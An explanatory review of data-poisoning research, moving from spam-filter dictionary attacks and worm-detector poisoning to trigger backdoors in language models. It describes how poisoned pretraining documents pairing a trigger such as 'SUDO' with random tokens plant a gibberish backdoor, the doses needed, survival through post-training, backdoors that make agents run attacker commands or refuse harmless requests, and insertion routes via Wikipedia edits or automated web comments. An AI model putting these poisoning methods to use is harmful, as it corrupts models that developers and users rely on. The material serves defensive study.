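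In 2004 Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested two filters by adding between 10 and 400 random words to a very short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114 caught every one. SpamBayes labeled 984 of the 1,000 versions unsure when they contained 50 added common English words, and labeled 943 ham (legitimate mail) when they contained 100. Words drawn from a full dictionary were about a quarter as effective, because fewer of them are typical of legitimate mail.

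SpamBayes developers were sceptical. Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, pointed out that common words should mostly score between 0.4 and 0.6, where SpamBayes ignores them. Meyer (2004), in the same discussion, repeated the test with the same short message, first on public mail similar to the original experiment's and then on his own mail.

| 1,000 versions with 100 common words added | Labeled spam | Unsure | Labeled ham |
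|---|---|---|---|
| Wittel and Wu, public mail | 0 | 57 | 943 |
| Meyer, public mail | 0 | 219 | 781 |
| Meyer, his own mail | 505 | 495 | 0 |

No version reached the ham band when Meyer trained the filter on his own mail, even with 400 words. Public collections combine mail from different sources, so a filter trained on them can learn to tell the sources apart as well as spam from ham. Nelson and colleagues also used a public collection to test the dictionary attack. Its creators had taken care to avoid obvious artifacts in the added spam, but the 36% of ham that the filter misplaced may not be a good estimate for any one person's mailbox.

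Padding a spam message can affect training later, when a user corrects the filter's mistake. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) demonstrated this on POPFile, a filter that counts every repetition of a word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming added the word "one" 1,000 times to a spam message, and POPFile accepted it as ham. "One" was only slightly more common in ham than in spam, but the 1,000 repetitions together outweighed everything else in the message. They then got three more spam messages through by repeating "thanks", "next" and "end", and corrected POPFile each time. After the third correction, POPFile classified a short, friendly email containing those words as spam.

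That is a focused attack with three messages, against a filter that the user corrected as instructed. It was demonstrated on only one email, with words chosen to match it. Guillion and Graham-Cumming list simple remedies, such as capping the number of times a word counts in a single message. SpamBayes already applies the strictest possible cap by counting each word only once per message.

Graham-Cumming had tried another way of corrupting a filter's training, to get spam delivered. He flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one invented eight-letter word, which lowered the estimated probability of every genuine spam word. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam messages through, and the filter became slightly better at recognising ham. In 2006 he concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real, but either impractical or defeatable.

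Ordinary padding also put many innocent words into people's spam folders, and so into their filters' training data. So for years, spammers unintentionally ran a weak version of the 2004 attack. It doesn't seem to have ruined the filters. Guillion and Graham-Cumming report that many filters did well in a public evaluation in 2005, and that random dictionary words made spam easier to catch. Legitimate mail rarely contains such words, so a filter trained on earlier spam containing them counts them as evidence of spam. This is reassuring about accidental poisoning, but less so about a deliberate attack with 90,000 words in each message.

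### The same attack on worm detectors

Researchers were finding similar weaknesses in systems that defend networks against worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. An automatic signature generator looks for patterns in suspicious traffic and writes rules, called signatures, that block any traffic matching those patterns. An attacker who controls what the generator learns from can make it write signatures that block legitimate traffic.

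*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) named one version after the immune system's reaction to something harmless. Nelson and colleagues describe how it works against a signature generator called Autograph. The attacker's computer first behaves badly enough for Autograph to mark it as suspicious, then sends traffic that resembles ordinary requests. Autograph writes rules from the patterns it finds in this traffic and begins to block other people's legitimate requests.

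The obvious defence is to check each new signature against a collection of known normal traffic and discard any that would block it. But Chung and Mok (2007) argued that this check fails when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and devised two more attacks that the check cannot stop. RONI has a similar limit because it also relies on a sample of good material and can only detect damage to things that resemble the sample.

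The correlated outlier attack, from Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), is closer to the dictionary attack. The attacker adds features of harmless traffic to malicious traffic, so that the detector learns to block both. Newsome and colleagues assumed a detector that uses only features indicating an attack, so no evidence of harmlessness could offset the poisoned features. SpamBayes also counts evidence that a message is legitimate, so a familiar sender or an ordinary header can still help an email full of poisoned words get past the filter.

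Newsome and colleagues observed that spammers didn't disguise their sales pitches until automatic filters became common, because they had no reason to. They expected worm authors to adapt in the same way once signature generators were widely deployed. By that reasoning, an absence of attacks on a system that hardly anyone uses is weak evidence of safety. SpamBayes and similar filters were in wide use by 2008, so the absence of dictionary attacks on them is stronger evidence.

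### Looking for real cases

There is very little evidence that anyone used a dictionary attack outside a laboratory. Postini had warned of false positives from padded spam, but it had a commercial reason to do so. Mason, by contrast, remarked that he had seen no such attacks in four years. This is one person's observation, but his work on SpamAssassin put him in a good position to notice them, and dictionary messages would have been hard to miss.

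His remark is much weaker evidence about focused attacks, because their messages look like any other spam and a victim who never sees a particular email might have no reason to look for it.

The closest thing to a real availability attack in this period is an allegation about antivirus software. In 2015 Reuters reported a claim that the security company Kaspersky had faked files to make rival antivirus programs flag harmless files as malicious. Kaspersky denied it, and the allegation alone doesn't establish that the attack took place. If the claim is true, the aim was the same as in the Berkeley work, to corrupt what a detector relies on until it blocks legitimate material. The motive would also be stronger than a spammer's, because a company may gain customers when a competitor's product malfunctions.

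The evidence is better for poisoning with the opposite aim. Google has described mass campaigns in which people falsely reported spam as "not spam" to teach Gmail's filter to let it through. This is Google's own account, but Google runs the filter and can see the reports. These were integrity attacks in which the attackers supplied the labels themselves. Nelson and colleagues did not allow their attacker to do this, and assumed that the filter would always learn the attacker's messages as spam. The Gmail attackers also had a much more direct incentive, since recipients might read any message that the filter learned to accept.

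## Why does junk text not ruin a neural network in the same way?

SpamBayes keeps one score for each word and uses it in every message. If a dictionary attack gives "invoice" a bad score, the word counts against an email from the bank as much as against another attack email. A language model instead estimates the probability of each next token from the tokens before it, so it can learn that random words follow other random words and still complete an ordinary sentence about an invoice.

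### One prediction for each context

Let $x$ be a context, meaning the tokens so far, and let $r(x)$ be the share of its occurrences in the training data that come from junk. A model that fitted its training data perfectly would give the next token $w$ the probability

$$P(w \mid x) = (1 - r(x))\,P_{\text{clean}}(w \mid x) + r(x)\,P_{\text{junk}}(w \mid x).$$

The total amount of junk affects the model's prediction only through $r(x)$. If "please find attached the" never occurs in the junk, $r$ is zero for that phrase, so the prediction is the same whether junk makes up 1% or 20% of the corpus.

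In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove that a small enough share of noise leaves the best model for the mixture unchanged, assuming that junk and clean text never share a context. They suggest that the same reasoning helps explain why one model can learn many languages, since each language is more or less noise to the others.

The assumption isn't quite true, because a random sequence can begin with "The", but it becomes nearly true after a few tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the chance that two random tokens match a given pair is about 1 in 2.5 billion.

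A more serious problem is that real models don't fit their data perfectly. A network uses the same parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for all contexts and trains for a limited number of steps, and learning the junk uses up some of both.

### What random junk costs

Ru and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on a web corpus with 1%, 5% or 20% random tokens mixed in. They then measured the loss on clean text, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity. It rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. If the loss started at 3, for example, a 1% rise would take perplexity from about 20.1 to 20.7, which few users would notice.

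They also tested the models on four text-classification tasks. With a linear classifier on top, average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and 71.3% for the one trained with 20% noise. Accuracy fell to 69.8% only when the noise came from a narrow band of the vocabulary, although that noise had raised the loss less than uniform noise did. The fall disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier. Ru and colleagues warn that random noise may harm later tasks, but these results only weakly support the warning.

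Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, used a different kind of junk. They corrupted up to half of the documents in a training set by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. They then fitted the loss to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta} Q^{\gamma}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $Q$ the share of uncorrupted documents. The other letters are constants.

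For language modelling they found $\gamma \approx 0.40$, and because this is well below 1, they take it as a sign that models are robust to moderate corruption. But $\beta$ was also about 0.40, so the formula depends almost entirely on the product of $D$ and $Q$. Corrupting half of the documents therefore has about the same effect as deleting them. The corrupted documents did no further damage, but the half of their text that was genuine doesn't seem to have helped either.

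The damage also shrinks as the training set grows. The fitted formula implies that corrupting half of the documents adds about 0.31 to the loss with 100 million training tokens, but only 0.05 with 10 billion.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. They replaced whole training sequences with random tokens and tested a model with a billion parameters on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They first trained some of their models briefly on artificial sequences from 1,000 small random networks.

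| Random sequences in pretraining | LAMBADA perplexity, no warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 113.7 | 76.5 |
| 5% | 130.0 | 83.1 |
| 10% | 141.8 | 86.6 |
| 15% | 159.7 | 94.2 |

Without the warm-up, 15% noise raised perplexity by 40%. That is hard to reconcile with a 1% rise in loss from 20% noise, even allowing for the different tests. The length of training probably explains part of the gap. Guo and colleagues trained their model on about 1.6 tokens per parameter, which is very little, while Ru and colleagues trained theirs on roughly a thousand times as many, going over the same corpus about 25 times (both calculated from their settings). Training for that long lets a model learn the clean text well despite the noise.

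Guo and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token affects the processing of the current one. As training went on, models without the warm-up relied more and more on earlier random tokens when processing later ones. So these models did treat junk as a separate kind of text, consistent with the argument, but doing so hurt their performance. Models with the warm-up relied less on the earlier random tokens, and the noise hurt their performance less.

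### Junk that reads like ordinary text

The argument from context applies only while $r(x)$ is small, and it may not be small for fluent junk, which occurs in the same contexts as good text. For example, a false statement about a country's capital begins with the same words as a true one.

The effect of false statements also depends on whether they agree with each other. Suppose a third of the documents that name a country's capital get it wrong. The right answer then has a probability of two-thirds. If the wrong documents name thirty different cities equally often, each of those cities gets about 1%, but if they all name the same city, it gets a third. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) finds in experiments with small models that consistent misinformation can be harder for them to filter out than varied errors. The paper presents this as a controlled finding,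 not as evidence about commercial models.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false documents and tested how this affected their decisions. The models played Guess the Capital, a game that scores their choice of card, which depends on the answers to factual questions. Even when a model answered the direct question correctly, the false documents pushed its choices towards the false answer. Accuracy in the game also fell by more than this shift could explain.

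A second test used a misleading claim from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The trained models' output sometimes left out the posts' inflated count but still included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. These failures mostly affect integrity rather than availability.

Poor-quality text can also reduce a model's abilities. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports a pilot study that continued pretraining existing models on junk posts from Twitter/X. The models did worse on several tests and began to skip steps in their reasoning. Later instruction tuning (training on example requests and answers) repaired only part of the damage. But this junk was concentrated and came after the original training, whereas junk posts scattered through a web corpus would be diluted by the other text.

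In model collapse, a related kind of decline, generative models get worse as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, distinguish it from poisoning because it can happen without anyone intending it. Synthetic text is fluent, so it shares contexts with human text, and over several generations the common patterns displace the rare ones.

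### Poison designed to do damage

Random tokens and bad posts are weak tests of an attack, because nobody designed them to do as much harm as possible. Researchers have tried harder to design harmful data for image classifiers, which are much smaller than language models and take less compute to retrain.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes the problem as a game in which the attacker moves first. The attacker chooses poisoned images to make the classifier err as often as possible, and the developer then trains it on those images together with the clean ones. To choose well, the attacker must work out how a change to each image would change the trained network. Lu and colleagues approximated this with a second network that turned ordinary images into poisoned ones, and they left the labels correct.

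Their main test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Adding about 1,050 poisoned images to 35,000 clean ones, or 3%, cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common network, from 95.0% to 89.4%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same share lowered the best classifier's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points.

Cruder poison had almost no effect. Adding 3% wrongly labeled images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.16 points. On MNIST, Lu and colleagues added as many wrongly labeled images as there were clean ones, and the accuracy of two neural networks fell by 0.1 points or less. They also found that two older attacks became weaker as the training set grew, even when the poisoned share stayed at 3%.

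A year later they had a much stronger attack. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, begin by choosing a set of bad parameters, then look for poison that makes training settle there. Training settles when the average gradient is zero. (The gradient shows how the parameters should change to reduce the error.) If $\lambda$ is the poisoned share of the data and $w$ the bad parameters, the attacker needs

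$$(1-\lambda)\,g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \lambda\,g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0.$$

The clean examples push the parameters away from $w$, so training can settle there only if the poison pushes back equally hard. The usual losses for classification limit how hard one example can push in the necessary direction. As a result, no poison can make training settle at $w$ if it makes up less than a certain share of the training data. Least-squares regression, which fits a line to data, has no such limit, so a single extreme point can have as large an effect as the attacker likes.

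The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10 under each attack.

| Poisoned images, relative to clean ones | 2022 attack | 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 16.4 |
| 100% | 17.2 | 18.3 |

The bad parameters that Lu and colleagues aimed for would have lowered accuracy by 21.7 points, and they calculated that reaching them exactly would take more poisoned images than clean ones. But that requirement applies only to those exact parameters, and 3% poison was enough to get close to them and do more than half as much damage. A classifier that is wrong on 19% of images instead of 5% is much worse, though still usable for many purposes. The dictionary attack did more harm to SpamBayes with 1% of the messages, though those messages contained most of the text.

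These figures favour the attacker, who knows the training data, the network's design and how the developer trains it. Some of the 2023 attack's strength also came from images with values outside the normal range. At 3% poison on MNIST, the best classifier lost 9.6 points to the unrestricted attack and 5.9 when Lu and colleagues kept the values within range. When they also used Sever, a defence that discards examples with unusual gradients, the loss fell to 4.4 points.

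The attacks are also hard to scale. The 2022 attack on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, and Lu and colleagues thought that poisoning larger image collections would require a lot of computation. Attacking the pretraining of a large language model in the same way would presumably require far more.

### Images that a network can't learn from

In another line of work, someone alters the entire training set. "Unlearnable examples" are images changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to stop a network from learning anything useful from them. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) notes that some researchers call the technique an availability attack, but its usual purpose is protection. A photographer might alter pictures before posting them so that a company can't train a good model on copies taken without permission.

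One explanation is that the changes act as shortcuts. If every picture of a dog carries the same faint pattern, the network can learn to recognize the pattern during training instead of learning what dogs look like. It then fails on ordinary photographs, which don't have the pattern.

The shortcut loses most of its effect if the training set also contains plenty of unaltered pictures, since the network can't classify those by the pattern. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) found that adding altered images to clean ones left accuracy close to what the clean images alone would give, though the paper's own method lowered it slightly when 10% to 30% of the images were altered. This is similar to the result for corrupted documents, which had about the same effect as missing ones. So photographers may be able to keep a model from learning much from their own work, but they can't spoil the model unless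 the company uses hardly any other pictures.

Even the protection is uncertain. Lu and colleagues mention criticism that unlearnable examples provide a false sense of security. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) proposes a stronger version but reports that it does less well against the best defences. Those defences, however, moderately reduce the accuracy of networks trained on clean images.

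### What else protects a developer

Developers of language models filter and deduplicate their pretraining data. Random tokens should be easy to filter because they have a very high perplexity, and deduplication would reduce 101 copies of the same word list to one. These ordinary steps would therefore probably stop a large dictionary attack of the 2008 kind.

But filtering is never complete. Guo and colleagues point out that filters can mistake rare but useful documents for low-quality ones, and that thorough cleaning is too expensive at the scale of the web. Ru and colleagues mention considerable nonsense in the Chinese text that OpenAI used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens.

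If junk gets past the filters and does serious damage, the developer will usually see it before releasing the model, either in the loss on clean text or in the results of standard tests. The damage is harder to notice when the junk is false but fluent. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model could answer a direct factual question correctly and still make worse decisions.

Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at different stages of training. If a model suddenly gets worse, they can go back to an earlier checkpoint, remove the recent data and continue. Xie and Hu suggest rolling back when a model's output becomes less diverse and its results on rare subjects get worse. Rolling back works best when the bad data arrives all at once. If an attacker's documents are spread evenly through the corpus, the earlier checkpoints were already trained on some of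 them.

### What a trigger changes

An attacker who wants to make a language model worse at everything has to compete with the clean text in every context, so the amount of poison needed grows with the training set. Souly and colleagues point out that even a small percentage of a large model's training data is an unrealistic amount to poison. They use 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens, and 1% of that is 2.6 billion.

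If a trigger string occurs only in the attacker's documents, the corpus has no clean examples of what should normally follow it. $r(x)$ is then close to 1 for contexts that contain the trigger, however small a part of the corpus those documents are. In all other contexts $r(x)$ stays close to zero, so the model behaves normally and passes the developer's tests. The same dependence on context that limits the damage from scattered junk therefore makes a backdoor harder to detect.

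The formula describes a model that fits its data perfectly, so it can't show how many poisoned documents a real network needs before it learns to respond to the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that this number stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow.

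## How does a trigger make a language model produce gibberish?

To plant this backdoor, an attacker writes documents in which random characters follow a rare string, and gets those documents into the pretraining data. Because the model is trained to predict what comes next in every document, it learns that random characters follow the string. If the string later appears in a prompt, the model writes random characters after it.

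Two teams have tested this kind of backdoor on models they trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2024 that the backdoor can survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. A year later, Souly and colleagues measured how many documents it takes to plant one, but they didn't test whether it survives that training.

### Chats with a nonsense reply

Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as short chats. The user's message was the trigger, and the assistant's reply was a different string of random characters in each chat, generated from 256 bytes. Because an attacker wouldn't know how the developer marks the turns of a conversation, the team copied the formats of five existing models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3. None of these matched the format their own models would later use. They scattered the chats at random through the pretraining data.

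They used the design of OLMo, a language model with public code and data, in five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo run, which saved computation but made the models weaker. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. In the main experiment, 0.1% of the tokens were poison.

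Post-training then had two steps, both on clean data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example conversations, so that the model learns to imitate the answers in them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

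Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before DPO. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the copy to give the better answer rather than the worse one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the finished chatbots by giving them ordinary instructions with the trigger at the end. This was a hard test because the poisoned chats had contained no instructions and had used other formats. The researchers measured the perplexity of each answer with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted answers above 100 as gibberish. Up to 100% of the poisoned models' answers exceeded that threshold.

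Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normally, and the team found no significant difference in their scores on the standard tests.

They then repeated the pretraining with less poison. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1% at every model size. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, or one token in 100,000, but not at 0.0001%.

Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage always meant the same number of poisoned tokens, and the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered. Larger models usually train on more text, so an attacker needs more poison for each new generation of models if the percentage matters, whereas the same few documents might keep working if the number does.

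### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, designed their experiment to separate the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on amounts of data proportional to their size, from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, regardless of model size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

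Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, about twice as many as these lengths suggest, probably because the team drew the random tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer's vocabulary and the models' own tokenizer split the resulting text into smaller pieces.

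Each model continued 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger. The attack counted as successful if the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations differed by more than 50, which meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the gap exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. Charts published by Anthropic show that the smallest model had the weakest backdoor, although the largest model should have had the weakest if the share mattered most. The smallest model's perplexity gap ended at about 240, while those of the two largest models reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the difference mostly disappeared, and the gaps for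 all four model sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

In comparisons between models of different sizes, a larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples might make up for the extra clean text it trains on. The runs with half and twice the data rule out this explanation for the smaller models. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, with no clear difference between training on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

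The same charts suggest that 100 poisoned documents were nearly enough. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters began to change after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 ended roughly where the change would have started. The minimum for these models may therefore be well below 250, but nobody tested a number between 100 and 250.

The perplexity gap is an average over 300 continuations, so it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. It could exceed 200 even if some continuations were fine. Souly and colleagues print examples from the 13-billion-parameter model that are plainly gibberish, but their result can't be compared directly with the "up to 100%" reported by Zhang and colleagues.

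### Comparing the doses

The two studies agree better when their doses are in tokens than when they are in percentages. The next table puts all the doses in order of size. (The token counts come from multiplying each share by 100 billion, or each number of documents by 1,680.)

| Dose | Poisoned tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.1% | 100 million | Up to 100% gibberish |
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% |
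| Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% | 1 million | Clear effect |
| Souly and colleagues, 500 documents | 840,000 | Success |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 420,000 | Success |
| Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | 168,000 | Failure |
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.0001% | 100,000 | No clear effect |

The results make more sense in tokens than in percentages. A share of 0.0001% had no clear effect in 2024, but 0.00016% was enough for a 13-billion-parameter model in 2025. Those doses were 100,000 and 420,000 tokens, a much wider gap, and every dose that worked had more tokens than every dose that didn't. The agreement is only rough, since the teams used different documents and measures, and only Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training.

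It is unclear whether the number of documents or tokens matters more, because neither team varied the length of its documents. The chats in the 2024 study were short, so a million tokens probably meant thousands of chats, far more than 250.

The answer would matter to an attacker who controls only a few web pages. Anthropic remarks that someone who could get one poisoned page into the training data could always make the page bigger, but this may help less than it seems. In runs with a different payload, Souly and colleagues needed more poison when they packed more of it into each batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update to its parameters. They suspect that the model has to be trained on the poison in a certain number of separate updates. In that case, a very long page would help only if the developer's software cut it into pieces and spread them through the training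 data.

On either measure, the poisoned share is far smaller than in the 2008 dictionary attack, where the poisoned 1% of messages held about three quarters of the tokens. Even a small share isn't necessarily easy to insert, but Zhang and colleagues calculate, from earlier work on editing Wikipedia just before its contents are copied, that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of OLMo's pretraining data that way. This is 270 times the smallest share that clearly worked for them.

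An attacker could also plant poisoned text in comments on web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that a comment planted on a suitable page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the final training data. At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents in. They give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they consider possible with automated commenting. But a comment of several hundred random tokens would probably attract more attention than an ordinary one.

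### Why gibberish is easy to learn

Neither team tested why so little poison is enough. Part of the reason is that few clean examples compete with the poisoned ones, which helps any backdoor with a rare trigger. The rest of the explanation is specific to gibberish and is conjecture, though it fits the results.

Producing gibberish is simple because the model doesn't have to understand the prompt or produce any particular words. Each poisoned document ends in a different random string, so memorising one doesn't help the model predict the next. Its best prediction after the trigger is to spread probability thinly over a large part of the vocabulary, whatever the text before it was about.

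At first, learning to do this reduces the model's loss considerably. Suppose a model expects an ordinary sentence to continue after the trigger and gives the random token that comes next a probability of one in ten million. The loss on that token is about 16. If the model spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens instead, the loss would be about 11. (These figures are illustrative.)

During training, the trigger probably matters only for the first few random tokens. After that, the text is visibly random, and a model that has seen junk elsewhere on the web can predict more junk without having learned anything about the trigger. The same should happen when the model writes. Its first few random tokens become part of its context, and the most likely continuation of random text is more random text, so the backdoor would only need to start the gibberish.

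Clean text may even help the model learn the backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to create a backdoor, but the same set could create a reliable one when they added clean examples with the same task and format. They argue that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous, because any of their shared features could be the cause of the behaviour. The clean examples share every feature except the trigger, so only the trigger can be the cause.

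Pretraining may work in a similar way. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues begin with ordinary text, and the corpus contains billions of tokens of similar text that stays coherent, so only the trigger distinguishes the two. This would help explain why four times as much clean text didn't weaken the backdoor. But the explanation is still a guess, because Clarke and colleagues studied fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and behaviours other than gibberish.

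### Why gibberish can survive post-training

The most obvious reason is that the trigger never appears in the post-training data. SFT and DPO score the model only on the prompts in their datasets, so neither step directly penalises gibberish after the trigger. Post-training can still indirectly change how the model responds to the trigger, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

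That can't be the whole explanation, because indirect changes can weaken or remove some other backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor created by poisoning 2% of the examples that taught models to refuse requests. It worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts after the poisoned SFT, but clean DPO deactivated it. Souly and colleagues also found that a backdoor that switched a model from English to German slowly weakened as they continued pretraining on clean text.

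Gibberish probably differs from other backdoor behaviours in how little of the learned behaviour has to remain after post-training. A perplexity test counts any sufficiently incoherent answer as a success, so post-training can distort the behaviour a great deal without making the attack fail. A backdoor that has to produce an exact command is much more fragile. If the command is 20 tokens long and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it will produce the whole command only about 12% of the time.

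A failed attack in the 2024 study supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor that would make models comply with harmful requests, but it didn't measurably survive post-training. The trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text, and at least some of those answers might have counted as successful denial-of-service attacks.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. In one version, they used the method of the 2024 study, with simulated chats in formats unlike the model's own and a rare string as the trigger. Poison again made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. They sampled 32 answers to each test prompt and counted a success if any contained the command. Even so, this version succeeded on at most 1% of prompts at every model size and stage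 of training.

With the same kind of poison at the same dose, gibberish had appeared in up to 100% of answers. The payload is an obvious difference between the two experiments, but Hu and colleagues also used another family of models, trained them to operate a computer's command line, and hid the trigger in extra material such as log files. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would plant gibberish and a fixed sentence in otherwise identical models and compare how quickly each fades during post-training.

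### What nobody has shown about 250 documents

Souly and colleagues did not assess how likely backdoors are to survive realistic post-training. They tested the gibberish backdoor during pretraining, on models that continue text but have not yet learned to hold a conversation. They did test the language-switching backdoor against a simulated version of alignment, the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful behaviour, by training models to answer German questions in English. This training nearly removed the backdoor from one model and greatly weakened it in another.

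Hu and colleagues write that both earlier studies demonstrated behaviour that survives SFT and DPO, but only Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this.

Together, the two results make it plausible that 250 documents could plant a lasting gibberish backdoor in a large chatbot. In the 2024 evidence, the effect of a million poisoned tokens survived post-training, and the 250 documents contain 420,000, which is not much less. But Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as chats specifically to make it more effective after post-training. The 250 documents were ordinary text with a trigger in the middle, and a model might not carry that pattern over to conversations as readily.

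Hu and colleagues had more success with documents that described the trigger and its effect in plain prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer, than with simulated chats. With the rare string, the descriptions succeeded on 10.5% of prompts in their 4-billion-parameter model after all post-training, while the simulated chats never succeeded. The researchers suggest that post-training on conversations overwrites a pattern of conversation more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. Nobody has compared the two formats for a trigger that produces gibberish.

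### Larger models and newer tests

The 13-billion-parameter models of 2025 still seem to be the largest pretrained to test this backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that they are much smaller than the most advanced models, and that gibberish was the only behaviour shown with 250 documents. If 250 documents were also enough for a training set of 10 trillion tokens, their 420,000 tokens would be about 0.000004% of it. That training set would be nearly 40 times as large as the one in the largest experiment.

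The training method may matter as well as the amount of data. Hu and colleagues note that many developers now add a phase of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and that nobody knows how well poison survives it. Souly and colleagues also trained their models on no more than 40 tokens per parameter. Training for much longer on clean text after the last poisoned document would give the backdoor more time to fade, although poison spread evenly through the data would keep renewing it.

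Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, reused the poisoned chats to study how the poison affects a model's predictions on clean text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included chats with a trigger and a reply of 256 random bytes. They used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies had, and didn't measure how often the trigger worked.

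They found that perplexity on clean text rises with the share of poison $\varepsilon$ approximately as

$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. Both change with the size of the model and as training goes on. So a gibberish backdoor isn't entirely free of side effects. Learning it takes up some of the model's capacity and training, as random junk does, even though its trigger never appears in the clean text.

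The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage on clean text shrinks as the dose gets smaller. Halder and colleagues prove that under standard smoothness assumptions it should be 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and much of their paper is an attempt to explain why. With an exponent of 1, a share of 0.00016% would do about 6,000 times less damage than a share of 1%. No developer would notice that in the ordinary variation between training runs. This is consistent with the earlier finding that poisoned models look normal without the trigger, and it means the damage on clean text gives developers little help in finding small doses.

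To settle the question for the largest models, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their own pretraining data, then check which still work after post-training. Only the companies that train such models can run this test at full scale, because it requires access to their data and every stage of training.

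## How else can a language model be put out of service?

Besides training models to produce gibberish, researchers have trained them to reply with almost nothing, refuse harmless requests, or write far more than requested. Other attacks do not change the training data and instead use the documents that a model reads while it answers.

### Answers two characters long

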